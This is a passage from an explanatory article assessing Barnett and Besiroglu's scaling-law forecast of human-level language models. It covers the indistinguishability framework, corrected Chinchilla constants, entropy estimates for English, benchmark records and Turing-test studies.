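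The judge stops at 90% confidence in either direction, which means odds of 9 to 1, or ln 9 = 2.20 nats. The verdict is right nine times out of ten, so the average evidence at the stopping point is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. Therefore

expected number of tokens ≈ 1.76 ÷ KL

For Chinchilla that is 1.76 ÷ 0.247, or about 7 tokens, which is roughly five words.

This number applies when the judge is reading human text. For text by the model, Barnett and Besiroglu's formula uses KL(Q‖P), which the scaling law does not provide. When a model is nearly perfect, KL(Q‖P) is close to KL(P‖Q), the divergence for human text, unless the model sometimes makes mistakes that people almost never make. An ideal judge would identify such a model sooner than its loss implies.

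The derivation also assumes that samples are independent, but each token of a text depends on earlier ones. To get around this, Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as a process whose statistics never change and can be learned from any long enough sample. They acknowledge that real language is not like this.

Human judges need more text than an ideal judge would. To account for this, Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence from each token by a constant, the slowdown factor. A judge needs ten times as many tokens if they update ten times too slowly or, on average, if they notice only a tenth of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu call the number of tokens a judge needs to recognise a model its k-performance. For Chinchilla, this is about 70 tokens with a slowdown of 10 and about 360 with a slowdown of 50.

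Nobody had measured the slowdown factor. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop once they were 90% sure of its source. In the meantime, Barnett's post suggested estimating the factor from one's impression of Chinchilla. Someone who thinks the model can reason coherently over the length of a tweet, but not a short blog post, should choose a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50. However, judging coherence is a different task from identifying a text's source, because a coherent text can still reveal its author through style.

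### From text length to computation

The forecaster then chooses how long a text the model must be able to write without being recognised as a model. Barnett used scientific research as an example and took the length of a typical paper, 3,000 to 10,000 words. He reasoned that producing a good, honest paper requires all the essential steps of research.

Longer texts require a smaller KL divergence and therefore more computation. Under the scaling law, with the best balance of model size and data, reducible loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.154 with the published constants. Making the text ten times longer therefore requires about three million times as much computation.

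A 3,000-word paper is about 4,000 tokens. Starting from Chinchilla's training run, which used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, the formula gives about 3 × 10³⁰ operations with a slowdown of 50 and 10³⁵ with a slowdown of 10. The task takes less computation if the judge is easier to fool. Barnett read his estimates off a chart of the same relationship. His central range, assuming 2022 algorithms, was also 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations, and he considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable upper bound. The largest training run at the time had used about 10²⁵ operations.

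Barnett described the result as a "soft upper bound" on the requirements for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the whole economy. If someone found a more efficient method than scaling up models that imitate text, the true requirements could be so far below the bound that it would be of little use. He thought the most likely outcome was that the framework would prove useless for forecasting transformative AI.

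He still preferred the method to the main alternative, Cotra's 2020 report, which estimates the computation needed for transformative AI by comparing it with biological quantities. Her estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cotra had considered extrapolating AI progress directly but rejected the idea because nobody could say what the vertical axis should measure. Barnett used loss, converted into a length of text. The Direct Approach has fewer assumptions to set by hand, and researchers can test it on smaller tasks such as chess.

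Barnett and Besiroglu combined the computation estimates with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to get dates. According to one commenter, the median date for transformative AI was about 2041. Another commenter entered 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations into researcher Tom Davidson's separate economic model and got dates between 2029 and 2044.

A third commenter noticed that the first version gave a 12% chance that transformative AI already existed, and only an 11% chance that it would arrive between then and 2027. Barnett said this was not so bad for a model whose inputs he had chosen without checking what they implied about the past. The full report includes a correction that moves probability away from amounts of computation that developers had already used and amounts slightly above them.

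### Corrected constants and an uncertain floor

Barnett had warned against putting much trust in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, and he later helped to correct it. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. When they refitted the formula, E rose from 1.69 to 1.82 nats and the other constants changed too. They found that the values differed because the original paper had rounded its constants too coarsely and its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit, which the original team confirmed.

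Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is closer to the floor, and further progress requires less compute. The table repeats the calculations above with both sets of constants.

| Quantity | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's reducible loss, nats per token | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Tokens for an ideal judge | 7 | 11 |
| Tokens with a slowdown of 10 | 70 | 110 |
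| Tokens with a slowdown of 50 | 360 | 560 |
| Operations for a 4,000-token text, slowdown of 50 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| Operations for a 4,000-token text, slowdown of 10 | 1 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³² |

The correction reduces the computation for a 3,000-word paper by a factor of roughly 100 to 400. This change is small compared with the range of Barnett's estimates, but it came from refitting the same experiments, without new evidence about models or judges.

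The form of the equation is also uncertain this far beyond the tested range. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on balancing model size and data holds up well, but the Direct Approach needs the formula to hold across many more orders of magnitude than anyone has tested. *Skaling* (2026) compared the formula with a modified version on several sets of training runs. The modified version usually predicted held-out results more accurately, but its advantage varied widely, and a variant of the original formula sometimes did better on the most distant predictions.

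A commenter on Barnett's 2023 post objected that E is not necessarily connected to the entropy of text. It is the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach in the limit, and another architecture could have a different E. Barnett agreed, but said that E should match the entropy if the models are flexible enough to represent the true distribution. He added that real models probably would not be that flexible, partly because they can use only a limited amount of earlier text.

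That concession matters more than Barnett's reply suggested. If E is 0.01 nats above the true entropy, an ideal judge will recognise the model within about 176 tokens on average, however much computation goes into the model. A judge with a slowdown of 50 will recognise it within about 8,800 tokens, which is shorter than a 10,000-word paper. To go unrecognised for 4,000 tokens on average, the model must come within 0.004 to 0.022 nats of the entropy, depending on the slowdown. Both figures are smaller than Besiroglu and colleagues' standard error for E alone, which is 0.03.

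### Is scientific work like internet text?

The same commenter asked why loss on internet text should be informative about scientific papers, since loss differs between kinds of text and scaling laws probably do too. Barnett had no scaling data for scientific text and hoped someone would supply it. Another commenter pointed out that developers had probably already trained their models on all the papers they could find. Additional data from elsewhere might keep lowering the average loss without making the models better at science.

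Important new papers also go beyond all earlier ones, so a model that imitates existing papers might only repeat what people already know. Barnett called this a good point. He replied that he wanted to estimate how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts, and that models such as GPT-3.5 could already write original poems. The poems show that imitation can produce new combinations, but a discovery also has to be true.

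A paper's length may also be a poor guide to the reasoning behind it. One commenter gave the example of equations that describe nature, which are short but require their discoverer to keep many things in mind. Another noted that most science depends on observation and experiment, which a model cannot replace by reading. Barnett agreed that science takes more than good thinking. He said he was mainly trying to predict when models could reason reliably at a human level over long texts, and he too questioned the assumption that transformative AI would follow.

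## How has the forecast held up?

Taken literally, Barnett's forecast has mostly failed so far. On published lists, the only models that score below 0.6 bits per character had probably seen the test text in training. If "human-level" means that people cannot tell a model's writing from a person's, the mid-2020s was about right for short conversations and too early for long stories.

### Benchmark scores after 2021

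Earlier in 2021, forecasters on Metaculus had predicted some of the same records that Barnett later extrapolated. They expected the record perplexity on One Billion Word to be 21.4 in January 2022, and it was 20.25. On WikiText-103, they expected the best model without extra training data to have a perplexity of 15.5 in February 2023, and the best had 14.8.

The table compares these scores with Barnett's lines, assuming 5.6 characters per word. At that rate, 0.6 bits per character is a per-word perplexity of about 10.3.

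| Benchmark | Barnett's dates for 0.6 bits | Record | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | November 2021, September 2022 | 14.8 (February 2023) | 0.69 |
| Penn Treebank (words) | July 2024, September 2024 | 20.5 (GPT-3, 2020) | 0.78 |
| One Billion Word | January 2029, April 2027 | 20.25 (January 2022) | 0.77 |

Language models missed both of Barnett's dates for WikiText-103. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models, lowered the record perplexity to 13.29 in November 2023, which is still 0.67 bits per character. Both dates for One Billion Word are still ahead, but its record has hardly changed. Metaculus recorded a perplexity of 20.3 in February 2023 for models without extra data, and Wizwand's *Language Modeling*, a machine-compiled list of results, still listed 20.25 as the best score in 2026. The perplexity would have to halve by April 2027 to meet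 the earlier date.

*What will be the best perplexity score by a language model* (Barnett, 2021) asked forecasters to predict the best word-level perplexity on the Penn Treebank by the end of 2024. The median of the 18 forecasters was 19.95, barely better than GPT-3's 20.5. They gave a 75% chance to a score above 12.66, so they thought it unlikely that Barnett's line would hold. Metaculus annulled the question on 1 January 2025, so it has no official answer. Wizwand lists 14.72 as the best Penn Treebank score, which would be 0.69 bits per character even if the unit is words.

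Barnett's trend lines included models with extra training data, so large models trained on web text should count too. In January 2023, between Barnett's two dates for WikiText-2 (June 2022 and October 2024), the benchmark's leaderboard listed a perplexity of 8.21 for a slimmed-down version of Meta's OPT-175B. That score is per token, while older entries there are per word. If a word averages 1.2 tokens, 8.21 per token is about 12.5 per word (0.65 bits per character), which is above the threshold of 10.3.

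Later models probably did cross the threshold. Wizwand lists a score of 4.59 on WikiText-103. Even at 1.4 tokens per word, that is a word perplexity of 8.4, or 0.55 bits per character. However, developers routinely train large models on Wikipedia, so this model's training data probably included the test articles. Wizwand also lists a score of 1.01 on the benchmark's validation text, which would mean a model predicted Wikipedia articles almost without error. No model could do that with unseen articles, so the entry must come from memorised text or a mistake.

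### Compression and the problem of memorised text

Compression offers another way to measure prediction. A program that encodes text using a model's probabilities needs about as many bits as the model's total surprisal, so better predictions give smaller files. Memorised text gives smaller files too, and *Llamazip* (2025), a study of compression with Meta's Llama models, proposes using a document's compressed size to detect whether a model saw it in training. The study also quotes a result from an earlier system, LLMZip, of 0.84 bits per character, well above 0.6, for a document that was probably not in the training data.

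The Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing Wikipedia, deals with memorisation by counting the decompression program toward each entry's size, so contestants gain nothing by hiding a copy of the text inside it. Forecasters on Metaculus expected the best entry by the end of 2025 to shrink the contest's file about 9.04-fold, or to 0.88 bits per character. This figure understates what large models can do, because the contest also limits computing time and memory.

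Researchers still use enwik8, one of Barnett's eight benchmarks, but not in a way that would extend his graph. *Diffuse to Compress* (2026) makes its final comparisons on the first tenth of the file and reports compression ratio and speed. *Information Capacity* (2025) ranks open models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they need.

The companies with the strongest models have largely stopped competing on the old benchmarks. Several of the low scores on Wizwand's list belong to methods for shrinking existing models, whose inventors use perplexity to check how much performance a model has lost. Meta shut down Papers With Code, the source of Barnett's data, in July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, though Coursera's *Papers With Code* notes that the data remain public. In 2026, nielz_r announced a replacement in *Reviving Papers with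 Code*. Its creator, who works at the AI company Hugging Face, uses AI agents to read papers and fill in the leaderboards, then checks the results by hand.

### Does 0.6 still look right?

Barnett took his entropy estimate of 0.6 from Shannon, but his 2021 post, *Forecasting progress in language models*, also quoted Gwern's summary of the literature, which put the true entropy at around 0.8. Large models have since given researchers a better way to estimate entropy than human guessing. Any model's score on unseen text is an upper bound on the entropy of that text.

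Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured 925 Reddit stories with Llama-3.3-70B and got 2.56 nats per token, or 0.92 bits per character at about four characters per token. They also tried to explain this number by modelling a text as a tree that splits at random into up to four parts, each of which splits again until single tokens remain. The entropy of such trees is about 2.5 nats per token.

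The agreement is striking but may be partly a coincidence. The trees describe how a text divides into parts, not which words it contains, and the result depends on the number of parts. However, Zhong and colleagues chose four because it best reproduced the sizes of the parts when a language model divided the stories by meaning, not to match the entropy. The best-fitting number was smaller for children's stories, which had lower entropy, and larger for poetry, which had higher entropy.

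*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) makes its estimate without a language model, using a statistical method that looks for repeating patterns in a stream of characters. The result was 0.77 bits per character for long English prose from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and 0.74 for 197 long pieces by GPT-5, so the model's prose was slightly more predictable. The method assumes that a text's statistics stay nearly constant throughout, which fits novels poorly.

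A deeper difficulty is that English may have no fixed minimum entropy. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek gave four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, increasing amounts of context. With 100 characters of context, the models' scores on web text were within Shannon's bounds. The scores kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. The models predicted a growing share of tokens with near certainty as context increased. Scores on Wikipedia articles showed the same decline, but poems were harder to predict and their scores seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether the differences between genres came from the texts or from the models' training data.

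One possible explanation is that a longer context helps only by revealing what kind of text the model is reading. If so, Scheibner and colleagues calculate that for some texts, the uncertainty left once the kind is known must be less than half a bit per character. Their results are also compatible with Wolfgang Hilberg's 1990 conjecture that the entropy per character falls towards zero as the context grows. Barnett's threshold would then depend on how much text a model can see, and 0.6 would be too high for a model with a long enough context.

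Raising the threshold would not make the literal forecast correct either. At 0.7 bits per character, the WikiText-103 record of February 2023 would count as human-level, but the ensemble beat that record nine months later, which proves that the earlier model could still be improved. At 5.6 characters per word, the entropy of that benchmark can be at most 0.67 bits per character. So 0.6 remains a reasonable guess for Wikipedia and news text, but nobody has shown that models can't go below it, and the known upper bounds for fiction are much higher.

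### Can judges tell models from people?

Barnett's later standard, indistinguishability, applies to long texts, but the best evidence so far comes from conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. A judge who cannot tell them apart will choose the model half the time on average.

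The judges and human chat partners were 126 students and 158 people from an online recruitment service. When the researchers told the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes LLaMa's result as statistically indistinguishable from that of the people it competed against.

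GPT-4.5's higher score is further from what a model indistinguishable from a human would get. Its judges detected a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so someone who knew about this bias could have done much better by reversing their verdicts. The judges mostly made small talk, and took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human.

Without instructions to adopt a persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Barnett had warned in 2021 that users might need expert skill in writing prompts, and in this test they did.

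Longer conversations did not help the judges much in a repeat of the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats (Dolan 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). Judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. In contrast, only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person in a test with no time limit (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot 2025, *A Rigorous Turing Test*). That test used an older model, so the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from the extra time.

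*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish experiment that tested whether a smaller language and a local culture would help judges identify a model. The researchers predicted beforehand that the judges would do better than chance. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 and undecided three. With so few games, the result fits a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 68%, so the judges could be moderately good but not excellent.

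Most readers do no better with written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written short self-descriptions and were right 50–52% of the time. In other studies, training raised accuracy only to about 55%, and poetry readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. But people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. They are the relevant readers here because Barnett's standard requires a good judge.

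Whether readers prefer AI-written text is a separate question. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) notes that ordinary readers often do, while experts tend to favour human writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared short excerpts and noted that a model could not yet write a narrative of thousands of words unaided while keeping its plot, themes and quality consistent.

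*StoryScope* (2026) is the most direct test at the length Barnett had in mind. It compared stories of about 5,000 words, written by people and by five language models in response to the same 10,272 prompts. Software was trained to tell the human stories from the others using 304 features of their narratives. It scored 93.9% on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, even after the researchers had edited the stories to remove differences in style. The five models' stories resembled each other and differed from the human ones in similar ways.

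This length is within the 3,000 to 10,000 words that Barnett later used for a scientific paper, and the models fail. The standard is also very demanding, and a good story can still be recognisable as a model's. By Barnett and Besiroglu's formula, an ideal judge could recognise a model at this length if its text differed from human text by only about 0.0003 nats per token.

A commenter on *Forecasting progress in language models* predicted this gap in 2021. The commenter expected models' handling of a text's large-scale patterns to lag behind their word-by-word prediction, and suggested measuring it separately. Scheibner and colleagues saw something similar in a small model they trained. Its predictions from short contexts soon came close to their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly.

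### Programming and other work

Barnett's prediction that language models would automate work, probably starting with programming, has held up well. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

People can also produce a whole book by guiding a language model through one short passage after another, and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* notes that such books have become popular on self-publishing marketplaces such as Kindle.

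The trend in perplexity explains only part of this success, because developers now also give their models a lot of further training on programming and reasoning.

### How other forecasters did

Shen and colleagues estimated that language models would write sentences that raters accept as human in 10 to 20 years, or 2027–2037 counting from 2017. That was probably too late, since models that pass as people in conversation could almost certainly do this. Yet Shen and colleagues associated that ability with a perplexity of 12 on One Billion Word, and the lowest published perplexity is still far higher.

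Ajeya Cotra's forecasts concerned AI that transforms the economy, so they do not directly conflict with Barnett's. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists her median as 2050 in her 2020 forecast and 2040 in her 2022 forecast. A human-level language model in the mid-2020s would be consistent with either date if businesses took many years to put it to use, as Barnett thought possible.

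Metaculus' *When will a language model be developed* (2021) opened on the same day as Barnett's Penn Treebank question and asks when a model will produce "approximately human-level output" when tested. The 36 forecasters' median was 5 June 2024, with a middle range from May 2023 to February 2027. That median was close to Barnett's date, although the smaller group forecasting the Penn Treebank did not expect scores to come near his threshold by then. By 2026, a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?* showed the estimate for human-level output as 18 February 2024. The human-level question was still open, two years after that date.

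Forecasters did much worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, describes a 2021 contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores for June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and the best model scored 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected about 13% and considered anything over 20% very unlikely, but the result was 50%. Jacob Steinhardt, the researcher who organised the contest, had expected even slower progress on MATH, though his forecasts a year later were much closer.

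Perplexity was easier to predict. The forecasters' errors on One Billion Word and WikiText-103 were only about 0.01 bits per character. They overestimated progress on Penn Treebank, where they expected the best perplexity of 2019 to be 39.6 and it was 50.1 (lower is better). AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected it to take years before models could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.
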